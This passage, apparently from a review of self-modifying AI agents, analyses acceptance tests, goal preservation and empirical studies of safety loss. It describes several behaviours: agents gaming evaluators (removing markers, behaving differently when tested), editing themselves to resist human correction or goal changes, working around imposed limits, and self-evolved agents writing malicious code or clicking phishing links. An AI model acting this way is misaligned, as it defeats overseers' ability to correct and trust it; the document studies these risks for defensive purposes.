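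| TRUST | The proportion of seriously harmful changes | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The greedy rule finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST because its good changes outweighed its bad ones over 30 rounds. However, its largest drop in score during a run averaged about 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

TRUST did far better here than its guarantee requires. The guarantee would allow 300 of 1,000 accepted changes to each lower performance by ten points or more, and it doesn't count smaller losses. Because a tie counts slightly in a change's favour, the first change would pass after 86 ties in a row. A change that removes a safety check could pass this way if none of the tasks depend on the check.

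### How much the agent could become

A system can use the same test tasks repeatedly if its designers limit in advance which models it could become. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) expresses this limit as *capacity*, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples to which a family of models can give every possible combination of yes and no answers.

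The family of rules that answer yes whenever the temperature is above some threshold has a capacity of 1. A suitable threshold can give either answer for a single temperature, but no threshold gives yes for 10° and no for 20°. For rules that answer yes whenever a polynomial in one variable is positive, the answer can switch up to as many times as the polynomial's degree, so the family of degree 5 has a capacity of 6.

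Capacity matters because a flexible enough family can fit anything. If it can give 100 examples every combination of answers, one of its models will match the correct answers perfectly, even if someone chose those answers by tossing a coin. A perfect score on the 100 examples then reveals nothing about the next one. For a family with capacity *K* (a different *K* from the number of candidates above), the gap between the measured and true loss of every model in it is, with probability 1 − *δ*, at most about

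*ε* = *c* × √((*K* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of examples and *c* is a constant.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps learning guarantees that hold for every kind of data if and only if a single capacity limit covers every version it can reach. A finite capacity for each version isn't enough. If version 10 has capacity 10, version 1,000 has capacity 1,000, and so on, any fixed number of examples will eventually be too small.

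Their acceptance rule has two conditions:

- The loss on the validation examples must fall by at least 2*ε* + *τ*, where *τ* is a minimum gain that the designers choose.
- The new model must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most *K*.

The term 2*ε* allows for errors in measuring both the old model and the new one, so each accepted change lowers the true loss by at least *τ*. This also limits the number of changes. For example, if *τ* is 0.01, a system that starts with a loss of 0.40 in a family whose best model reaches 0.10 can accept at most 30 changes, however long it runs.

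Any computer with finite memory has a capacity limit, so in practice the size of the limit matters only relative to the amount of data. If an agent's whole harness has to fit into 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, its capacity is at most about 80,000, and a reusable test that accepts any gain above 0.05 would need about 44 million tasks. This is more than the 11 million fresh tasks that Wei and colleagues' rule needs for 1,000 rounds, but far fewer than the 16.6 billion it needs for a million rounds.

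The theorem concerns guarantees, and models can learn well without one. Large neural networks often do well on new data even though they could have fitted random answers. Wang and colleagues reply that a self-modifying agent may increase its capacity hundreds of times, and that the risk accumulates. In their main experiment, a program moved to polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30, using 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. When it accepted every increase that didn't raise the training loss, its error on new data reached 0.409. With the two conditions, the error was 0.350, which was close to the best possible because the experimenters had flipped 35% of the answers at random.

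The experiment shows that unchecked growth can do damage, but it only weakly supports the capacity limit. The limit was 31, which is the capacity of a degree-30 polynomial in one variable. If the team counted capacity this way, the limit never rejected anything and the benefit came entirely from the first condition. The team also set the constant *c* to 0.10, which is too small for the worst-case guarantee. With *c* at 1, a change would have had to lower the loss by about 1.5, which is impossible for a loss between 0 and 1.

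### Better today, harder to correct tomorrow

The title of Wang and colleagues' paper refers to a conflict between immediate utility and later learning. They consider an agent that accepts an edit whenever it can prove that the edit will immediately increase its utility. If the utility function rewards both fit to the current data and capacity, the agent can keep finding edits that increase its utility. Each edit looks rational, but the agent eventually has too much capacity to learn reliably from its data.

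Few designers would reward capacity for its own sake, so this version of the result applies to few systems. But capacity can also grow as a side effect of edits that improve the score. In principle, the Gödel machine would avoid this problem because its utility covers the rest of its lifetime and so includes later losses from poor learning, which a test on current tasks doesn't measure.

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) extend the worry to human correction. They call a system *teachable* if it can still learn from corrections after modifying itself. An agent that learns from both task rewards and human feedback might edit its learning procedure to give the feedback less and less weight. Its scores may stay the same or improve, so the edits would pass an ordinary acceptance test. People would notice the damage only when they tried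 to correct the agent and it hardly changed.

Their experiment trained a small classifier on artificial data and compared stopping early with continuing:

| Measure | Stopped early | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Improvement after a fixed set of corrections | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |

Accuracy barely changed, while the gap almost doubled and the corrections helped about 12% less. The pattern fits the argument, but the drop in how much the corrections helped is 0.0006, and the reported uncertainty on each figure is more than 0.003. The classifier also only trained for longer and didn't modify itself. Cai and colleagues give a theoretical example of a related problem, in which a successful first update leaves the agent unable to produce any more changes that would qualify.

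An acceptance rule could directly test how well a modified agent learns from corrections. The evaluator would give a fixed set of corrections to a copy of each candidate, then measure how much the copy improved on related examples it had not seen. Wang and colleagues suggest rejecting edits that push this improvement below a set minimum. They add that the rule has to be outside the agent's control.

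### Reused tests and new kinds of task

These guarantees depend on the test tasks being a fair sample, and reusing the tasks can undermine this even if the agent never sees the correct answers. Suppose an agent answers 200 yes-or-no questions by looking up its answers in a list stored in its harness. Each round it flips a different answer in the list, and a greedy rule keeps the flip if the score rises. After 200 rounds the agent gets every question right, but it has learned nothing that would help with a new question.

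Wei and colleagues warn that keeping the test secret and correcting for the number of comparisons do not solve this problem. They name two existing systems, HarnessBank and Self-Harness, that reuse tasks when screening changes. Wang and colleagues' rule allows reuse only if the designers fix the family of models, the capacity limit and the margins before anyone looks at the validation data.

TRUST also reuses its tasks, and requires stronger evidence when a task has appeared before. When Gao and colleagues switched this correction off in one set of runs, 23.33% of accepted changes brought no improvement, compared with none at its strongest setting. The guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough, and they offer no way to work out the right size from the data.

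A change that passes its test can also make the system worse when new kinds of task appear. Suppose a change improves the average score by 0.05 on the old tasks. Later, 5% of the work is of a new kind, which the old version could do and the new version always fails. The overall effect is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05, a loss of 0.0025, even though the original test was accurate for the tasks it covered. Cai and colleagues can subtract an allowance for such shifts from their guaranteed gains, but only if someone knows how large the shifts will be.

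### Harms that can still pass

A larger sample makes the estimate of the evaluator's score more precise, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of what people want. Wei and colleagues write *η* for the largest difference between the evaluator's average loss and the true loss for any version under comparison. The condition for accepting a change then becomes

Δ̂ + √(2 ln(*KT*/*δ*) / *m*) + 2*η* < 0.

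With a margin of 0.05 and *η* at 0.03, the measured loss has to fall by more than 0.11. The value of *η* has to come from other evidence, such as independent human assessment. It also has to hold for versions that score well by objective hacking, where the difference may be much larger than usual. Testing version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine on more tasks would only have confirmed its perfect score. If nobody can put a limit on *η*, the rule gives no assurance about harms that the evaluator misses.

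A change that causes rare disasters can pass a test even if the evaluator recognises them. Suppose a change causes a disaster in one task in 100,000. A test with 11,050 tasks has about a 10% chance of including one. If it does, the disaster adds at most about 0.0001 to the average loss, because the loss is capped at 1 and a disaster counts the same as any other complete failure. Designers could reject a change after a single disaster, but they would still miss this change's disasters about 90% of the time.

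The rules also assume that a version behaves in use as it did in the test. Ofria's organisms broke this assumption by copying themselves slowly only when tested, and adding more tasks in the same test environment would not have revealed the difference. Changes can also cause harm in combination. Wei and colleagues note that a component that works correctly by itself can alter data that other components share, so the system has to test the whole agent after merging edits.

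Some harms appear only after the test has ended. A note that solved one user's problem may become a standing rule and spread to teams with different permissions. Once someone notices, the system can restore an earlier version, but this doesn't undo a data leak, an injury caused by a robot or a patient's missed chance of treatment. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping emergency stops, limits on force and speed, and authorisation checks where the agent can't edit them.

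## Whether good programming is enough

Emergency stops and authorisation checks cost money and slow a system down, so it is fair to ask whether a well-written program needs them. The argument that it doesn't goes like this:

1. A program does only what its code says.
2. Competent programmers can write code that matches their intention.
3. A system made this way will change itself only in ways that preserve that intention.
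4. Harmful change is therefore a sign of poor programming, and separate limits are unnecessary.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, defended the first half of this in the journal *Science* in 1960. He wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* also records his view that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

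Samuel was replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can produce things people didn't put into them. Wiener's main example was Samuel's own checkers program at IBM, which could clearly beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. His view was reasonable for the computers of the time, but few of them rewrote themselves.

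### The strongest version

The argument gets much stronger if "competent" means more than experienced. Suppose a team writes a formal specification of what the system must do, asks outsiders to review it, and proves that the code meets it. The team then runs the system through millions of simulated cases to look for situations the specification doesn't cover, and lets the system replace itself only with a version proven to meet the same specification. Researchers in Australia completed a proof that code meets its specification in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of C code. Yampolskiy suspects that proving a slightly modified program safe again may be easier than starting with completely new code, so the proofs might remain practical as the system changes.

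Such a system would start with very few ordinary bugs, and no later version could violate the specification if the proofs and their assumptions were right. A separate limit would seem to add little or nothing.

But requiring a proof for each new version is an acceptance rule, so the system's self-modification is already bounded. If the system cannot change the rule or the proof checker, they are the kind of separate limit that is unnecessary according to the argument. If the system can rewrite them, the rule holds only as long as the system keeps it, and the argument depends on the claim that a well-made system will keep it.

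### What the code says and what people meant

Apart from hardware faults, a program does only what its code specifies, but this rules out very little unwanted behavior. The Avida organisms that evaded their test executed their instructions exactly, and so did the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers its evaluator relied on.

The code of a self-modifying program also keeps changing, and after enough rewrites it may not contain a single line that a person wrote. Even unchanged code can behave very differently on different inputs. A program that runs whatever script it finds in a folder will delete your photos if the script contains a command to do so, and nobody will find that command by reading the program.

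The second premise, that competent programmers can write code that matches their intention, can fail when they leave something out of the specification. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. To add numbers, suppose it makes 10,000 bottles a day and customers buy 8,000. After six months, the owner has about 360,000 unsold bottles and may be bankrupt. The program has no bugs, and a team could prove that it makes as many bottles as the machinery allows. A week of testing might not reveal the problem either, because the 14,000 bottles left in the warehouse could look like sensible stock.

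Wiener's other example is a machine that learns when to launch missiles. It couldn't learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

Defenders of the argument can reply that ignoring sales was poor programming, and in hindsight it was. But if every harmful result counts as proof of poor programming, then "good programming prevents harm" is true by definition, and it can't help a team decide, before switching a system on, whether that system needs a limit. The team needs a standard it can check in advance, such as "the code meets its specification and passes these tests", and the bottle factory could meet that standard while ignoring sales.

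### When nobody writes the behaviour down

Most current AI systems add another gap between code and intention, because they learn most of their behaviour from data. Programmers write a training program, which shows a neural network many examples, measures the network's errors and adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The programmers don't write the rules that the finished network follows.

Suppose a network learns to sort photos of ripe and unripe tomatoes, and the photographer took all the pictures of ripe ones in the afternoon. The network may learn to recognise afternoon light. The training program worked perfectly, since the errors on the photos fell to zero. A team could prove that the program adjusts every weight correctly and still not know how the network will sort a photo of a ripe tomato taken in the morning.

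Samuel's claim that machines follow rules specified by the programmer remains true of such a network, but those rules specify only how to adjust the weights. Wiener wrote that designers of even the simple learning machines of his day lacked an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machines reached their conclusions. He thought people could probably understand any machine they built eventually, but that it might take them much longer than the machine needs to act.

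A team that tested the tomato sorter on photos from different times of day would find the fault. But the team's confidence would then depend on having thought of the right test rather than on the quality of the code, and the limits of testing described earlier would apply.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

The third premise, that a well-made system preserves its purpose when it changes itself, has better theoretical support. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argues that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems will protect their goals from modification. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

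An agent compares actions by how well they serve its current goal. If it gives itself a different goal, its future versions will work towards that instead, and the current goal will suffer. A chess robot would therefore refuse to add checkers to its goals, because it would then play less chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of an agent that loves books and somehow acquires the goal of burning them, which would make it work against everything it used to care about. Even a subtle change of goal could affect an agent's entire future, so Omohundro expects such agents to study themselves closely and write their goals down explicitly before they change their own code.

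Philosophers treat this as a case of *instrumental convergence*. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that is roughly the idea that some goals are useful for a very wide range of other goals, so we can predict that an agent will pursue them even if we don't know its final goals.

The tendency to preserve goals has exceptions. Omohundro describes an agent that might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals, because a credible threat of retaliation could protect it. An agent with very little memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products.

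In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow checks how general the tendency is by giving an imaginary agent random desires. In one example, the agent can choose prize *a* or prize *b* if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose *a* if it changes them. The three possible outcomes are keep and get *a*, keep and get *b*, and change and get *a*. Suppose the agent's desires give each outcome an independent random value from the same distribution. The agent will change its desires only if the third outcome has the highest value, so it keeps them two times out of three.

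This is a bias towards keeping desires, but far from a certainty, and Gallow also gives a case where the bias disappears. An agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but each press makes it want to press the right one instead, so it has to accept a change in its desires to get what it currently wants.

Some philosophers reject the argument itself. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, because it does what the goal requires while it has the goal and has no goal to fail at afterwards. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replies with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because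 she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

The critic is right about any agent that judges the future by its current goal, but Rhyss's point is that rationality alone doesn't force an agent to judge it that way. A programmer who wants a system to preserve its goal therefore has to design it to do so, because intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Three agents at a chessboard

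Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out which design features an agent needs to preserve its goal. Their agents have a *policy*, the rule by which they choose actions, and a *utility function*, which gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An action can include replacing either of them. Each agent picks the action with the highest expected value,

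value = E[*u*(*h*ₜ) + *γ* × *u*(*h*ₜ₊₁) + *γ*² × *u*(*h*ₜ₊₂) + …],

where *h*ₜ is everything that has happened up to step *t*, *u* is a utility function, E is the average over what the agent thinks might happen, and *γ* is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Two details of this formula are open. The agent could score future steps with the utility function it has now or with the one it will have by then. It could also assume that its present policy will choose its future actions, or take account of any new policy.

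In Everitt and colleagues' example, a general-purpose agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that changes its own utility function, so that it gets a score of 1 whatever happens.

Suppose the agent has 100 games left to play, gets 1 for each win and 0 for anything else, and would win 60 games with its present policy. For simplicity, we ignore discounting. After changing its utility function, the agent would have no reason to prefer good moves, so we assume it would play at random and win 5 games. A second command would replace its policy with one that always resigns. The table shows the total score that three kinds of agent would expect from each option.

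| | Change nothing | Switch to "always score 1" | Switch to "always resign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Ignorant agent | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic agent | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Games it would actually win | 60 | 5 | 0 |

The *hedonistic* agent scores each future game with the utility function it will have at the time. It expects 100 points from changing the function and 60 from leaving it alone, so it makes the change. After that, its only goal may be to stop anyone from changing the function back. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could end up pursuing only its own survival and be hard to stop, although it might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

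The *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves, whatever it does to itself. Suppose it can send the "always resign" command along with its next move. It expects 60 wins whether or not it sends the command, so it has no reason to avoid sending it. If it does send it, it will never win again. This could happen to any agent whose designers forgot that its actions can affect the agent itself.

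The *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts its future moves from the policy it will actually follow. It expects 5 wins from "always score 1" and none from "always resign", so it rejects both. It might accept a rewrite that chooses the same moves in half the time, since it would still expect 60 wins.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. If the next version would act worse after some observation the agent considers possible, choosing that version would lower the expected value, so an optimal agent won't choose it. The next version is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each version after it.

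This result is the best support for the argument from good programming. It shows that an agent with no outside limit on how it changes itself can still make only harmless changes. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers don't have to penalise self-modification in the utility function.

The guarantee requires the agent to know which of its actions will modify it and to choose perfectly from the start, so it doesn't cover systems that modify themselves because they aren't good enough yet. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent reaches by following its plans, so a later version might behave badly in other situations. And it doesn't stop the agent from tampering with what it observes. If its utility depends on the wins that the chess program reports, a realistic agent may leave its own code alone and hack the chess program.

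The language-model agents described earlier don't calculate any of these three values. Programmers can't make such an agent realistic by changing a line of code, because much of what it pursues is encoded in its weights.

### How a small error can grow

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to Everitt and colleagues' result when the agent is only nearly perfect. They consider four kinds of imperfection:

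- The agent sometimes makes choices that are slightly worse than the best one.
- Its utility function differs slightly from what people want.
- Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong.
- It discounts the future too heavily.

Only the first kind gets worse through self-modification. To see why, take a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the maximum possible total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose the agent's choices at the start fall short of the best available by at most *ε* = 0.1, which is 1% of that maximum. How bad could the version running at step *t* be?

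1. Let *δ* be the value that this version loses from step *t* onwards, compared with the original version in the same situation.
2. From the point of view of step 1, this loss is a long way off, so it counts for only *γ*ᵗ⁻¹ × *δ*.
3. The agent's choice at step 1 can cost at most *ε*, so *γ*ᵗ⁻¹ × *δ* ≤ *ε*. Dividing both sides by *γ*ᵗ⁻¹ gives

*δ* ≤ *ε* / *γ*ᵗ⁻¹.

The permitted loss grows by about 11% with every step until it reaches the maximum of 10. The next table compares this imperfection with two of the others, using an error of 0.01 in the score for each step and an error of 0.01 in the probabilities the agent assigns to events.

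| Step | Largest loss from imperfect choices | From a wrong utility function | From wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 31 | 2.36 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 41 | 6.77 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |

A simple agent shows how this can happen. It earns the maximum reward for 44 steps, and at each step it hands over to a new version of itself. The version that takes over at step 45 does nothing from then on. Discounted to step 1, the loss is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the agent's first choice was within the permitted 0.1. Tětek and colleagues use this type of agent to prove that the worst case can come very close to the bound. An agent that can't modify itself, and whose choices are within 0.1 of the best in every situation, would still be within 0.1 at step 45.

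The other three imperfections don't compound, because the agent still chooses perfectly by its own standards. It has no reason to adopt a successor it considers worse, so its error stays the same size. For example, the loss from a wrong utility function is at most 2*ε* / (1 − *γ*), which doesn't depend on *t*. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate the option it picks by *ε* and underrate the best one by *ε*.

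An error that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose people want a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a maximum total reward of 100, but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose either full reward for seven steps and nothing afterward, or nothing for seven steps and full reward forever after. The agent takes the first option because, at its own discount factor, that option is worth 5.2 and the second is worth 4.8. At the discount factor people want, this choice gives up about 86 of the possible 100 points, without any self-modification.

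Tětek and colleagues stress that their bound describes the worst case, which not every imperfect agent will reach. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. The speed of the loss depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same 1% error, a total loss would take about 460 steps instead of 45. Someone who cared as little about the future as the agent does would have no reason to object, since the loss as seen from step 1 never exceeds 0.1. The result is worrying when designers use discounting only to make planning easier and still care about what the system does later.

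The result shows that, in the worst case, a nearly perfect agent does not stay nearly perfect, although Everitt and colleagues' theorem might have suggested that it would. The argument from good programming therefore has no safety margin for small imperfections in the agent.

One remedy, by the same analysis, is to restore the first version. This loses at most *ε* in any situation where that version is still within *ε* of the best, and it may gain far more. In the example, restoring it at step 45 would bring another 44 good steps, and restoring it every 40 steps would avoid the loss completely. But the agent can't be relied on to do this, so the schedule and the saved copy need to be kept where it can't change them.

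### Stable goals protect mistakes too

Preserving an agent's goal perfectly is good only if the goal is right. Suppose a realistic agent runs the bottle factory with the goal of making as many bottles as possible. The owner realizes that the goal should have been to sell as many as possible, and wants to change it. The agent judges this proposal by its present goal. Over the next 100 days, it expects to make 1,000,000 bottles if it keeps the goal and 800,000 if the owner changes it. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, the same reason that kept the chess agent from ruining itself.

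Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent will resist such changes. They list two related problems. Designers may want an agent to start with a provisional goal and refine it by learning from people, but a realistic agent would foresee that learning will change its goal and would rewrite itself to stop learning. The agent might also remove the part of its program that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because experiments usually give worse results in the short run. It could then remain stuck with a mistaken picture of the world.

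A stable goal therefore makes the second premise, that programmers can write code that matches their intention, much more important. If the system defends its goal, programmers have to get that goal right the first time, whereas they could start with a good enough version in a system that people can correct.

### What each defence catches

Good programming and separate limits fail in different ways. The table compares them for five kinds of error.

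| Error | Good programming | A separate limit |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in the code, such as a reversed sign | Proofs and tests find most of these | Helps only if the result crosses the limit |
| Something missing from the specification | Reviewers find it if they think of it | Helps if the harm crosses the limit, whatever caused it |
| A network that learned the wrong thing | Tests find it in the situations they cover | Helps if the network can act only through the part that the limit controls |
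| Gradual decline over many versions | Comparing each version with the last one can miss it | Regular comparison with a saved version can find it |
| Harm that stays within the limit | Better goals and tests may prevent it | No help |

A limit is most useful when people haven't foreseen what will go wrong. Suppose the bottle factory has a switch that stops the machines when the warehouse holds 50,000 bottles. If 2,000 bottles a day went unsold, the machines would stop after 25 days. The engineer who installed the switch didn't have to predict weak sales, and it would also work during a lorry drivers' strike or after a bug in the order system. But someone did have to foresee that the warehouse could overfill, and it still takes good design and testing to prevent bottles from shattering when people open them.

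Using both a good program and a switch is much safer than using either alone, as long as they fail for unrelated reasons. If the factory's program would overfill the warehouse in one month out of 1,000, and the switch fails one time in 100, both will fail together in about one month out of 100,000. If both get their figures from the same faulty bottle counter, the switch will fail whenever the program does, so adding it makes the factory no safer.

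### Is a limit only more code?

Many limits are themselves programs, so if we can't trust programmers to write a safe system, it's unclear why we should trust them to write a safe limit.

The main reason is that the limit's task is much simpler. The program that runs the factory has to deal with orders, machines, staff and suppliers, while the warehouse switch compares two numbers. A team can check every line of the switch's code, or prove it correct once, since nothing rewrites it. The team also only has to specify one thing that people definitely don't want, like an overfull warehouse, rather than describe everything they do want. Some limits aren't code at all, such as a relief valve on a boiler or a missing network cable.

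So the objection is partly right. A badly written limit gives little protection, and a system with good limits still depends on good programming. It doesn't follow that the limits are unnecessary.

A more serious objection, from Omohundro, is that limits won't hold against a sufficiently intelligent system. If changing itself would serve its goals, it will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If designers deny it access to its own machine code, it could write a new program that runs on top of the old one and modify that instead. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it could build a separate agent to do the forbidden computations. Omohundro considers it hopeless to block every route and recommends accepting self-improvement and designing the goals well. Everitt and colleagues also think that building an agent that doesn't want to make harmful changes is more robust than trying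 to stop one that does.

Yampolskiy also worries that as a system becomes more rational, it may come to treat the constraints its designers programmed as biases and remove them. Goal preservation wouldn't prevent this, just as a Gödel machine's proof requirement doesn't protect a safety check that adds nothing to the machine's utility.

This objection should make designers cautious about relying on limits alone, especially with systems much more capable than the people who built the limits. But it isn't a reason to rely on programming alone, since Omohundro's alternative works only if the designers get the goals right. A weaker system may never find a way around the warehouse switch, and a system with the right goals would have no reason to look for one. The switch is most useful when the goals are slightly wrong and the system isn't capable enough to get around it.

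A limit also has to work quickly enough. Wiener compares people who supervise fast machines to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they can't feel the position of their legs. The owner of the bottle factory could have turned off the machines on any day of those six months, but didn't know there was any reason to.

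## What happens to safety behaviour when AI agents update themselves

AI agents that update themselves can get better at their work while also becoming more willing to help with something harmful. A score that measures only task performance won't show this. *Safety behaviour* here means behaviour such as refusing to write malicious software, avoiding fraudulent websites and protecting private data. Language models learn most of it in training, so it can weaken even if no one deletes any code.

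In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this kind of unintended change "misevolution" and look for it separately in an agent's memory, weights, workflow and tools.

### Lessons from past work

SE-Agent is a coding agent that writes down lessons from its attempts and reads them before later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a coding model from Alibaba, and let it practise on 50 bugs for three rounds. The share of bugs it repaired rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, first without the lessons and then with them.

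With the lessons, the model's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of answers fell in between, for example because the code was irrelevant or incomplete. The model's weights were the same in both cases, and the lessons came from ordinary bug repairs.

A second experiment tested whether agents copy bad habits from memory. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with six invented records of earlier conversations. In one case, a customer asks about the exchange policy, and the records suggest that refunds earn the best ratings, so an agent might issue a refund nobody asked for. All seven models behaved safely without the records. With them, GPT-5 made an unsafe choice in 14 of the 40 cases in one run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made no unsafe choices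 in the finance cases, which included a user who wanted advice on stealing from a grandmother's retirement account.

The researchers wrote the records themselves, so this experiment shows that models follow a misleading memory but doesn't show how often they build one. In a follow-up, an agent built its own memory over 100 simulated customer conversations. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable at first, then suddenly got much worse at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. A single lucky success may be enough to teach an agent a bad rule, although ten questions are too few to show how common this is.

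### Changes to weights, workflows and tools

In Absolute Zero, a language model trains itself by setting coding problems, trying to solve them, running Python to check the answers and updating its weights. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training, and all four had become less safe. They also tested two models on 400 harmful requests every ten steps over 200 steps of training. The share of safe answers drifted downward over the whole run, whereas the change in the refund experiment was sudden.

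Another agent trained itself to operate desktop software, and its success rate in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Before the training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Afterwards, it carried out such instructions and clicked on phishing links.

The workflow test used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise calls to a language model. It started with a single call and searched for 20 rounds, scoring each workflow on coding problems. The best workflow asked the model for three independent solutions and picked one. Accuracy on the coding problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and harmful completions rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

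Nothing in this workflow looks dangerous, but the step that picks a solution tends to prefer the more detailed one, and a refusal contains no code. If each of the three attempts had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so this is only a rough explanation, but it shows how refusals can become rare even if the model hasn't changed.

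The tool experiments are weaker evidence of decline because neither compares an agent with an earlier version of itself. The agents may have been just as careless from the start. In one experiment, agents built a tool for a harmless task and could reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, either because the tool had a security flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In the other, agents had to decide whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. Even the most cautious model refused the software only 7.28% of the time.

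Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for most of these problems:

| What changed | Remedy | Measure | Without the remedy | With it | Before the agent changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals | 54.4% | 66.9% | 99.4% |
| Weights | Extra safety training on 1,000 examples | Safe answers | 59.5% | 62.75% | Higher than with the remedy |
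| Workflow | An instruction not to pick unsafe solutions | Refusals | 5.6% | 13.1% | 36.3% |
| Outside tools | An instruction to check the software first | Refusals | 7.28% | 69.0% | No comparison |

The instruction about memory is worth having because it didn't reduce the number of bugs the agent repaired. But none of the remedies restored the original behaviour in the cases that had a baseline for comparison. The workflow remedy also depended on people finding the weak step first, and a system that keeps redesigning its workflow may create new weak steps.

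### Does self-training differ from ordinary training?

The safety problems in the self-training results may not come from the model choosing its own lessons. Shao and colleagues checked the problems and solutions that one Absolute Zero model had generated and found only harmless coding tasks. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the correct solutions by ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The fine-tuned copy gave safe answers to 52.25% of harmful requests, compared with 63.5% for the model that had trained itself.

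Ordinary fine-tuning was therefore more damaging, at least for this model. This fits earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety behaviour. Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to improve at a task may be the main cause.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because both copies were under such pressure and the two methods may have changed the weights by different amounts. Both copies also learned from material the model had generated, so the experiment can't show whether human-written problems would have been safer. It does show that a model can lose safety behaviour without training on any harmful examples.

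### Is it the memories or the longer prompt?

An agent with memories also has a longer prompt, and long prompts can distract a language model from its other instructions. The SE-Agent experiment can't rule out this effect because it had no comparison with an equally long prompt. The wording also differed, since the prompt with lessons included an instruction to use them to help complete the current task.

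In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from that of content. They tested seven models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2, on websites and in simulated households. The agents collected memories only from harmless tasks. With a fixed set of memories, the rate of harmful completions rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

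For five of the models, they then removed the memories and made the standing instructions longer by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that each agent completed. Here the agents kept adding memories as they worked, so the figures differ slightly from those for agents with a fixed set of memories.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
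|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

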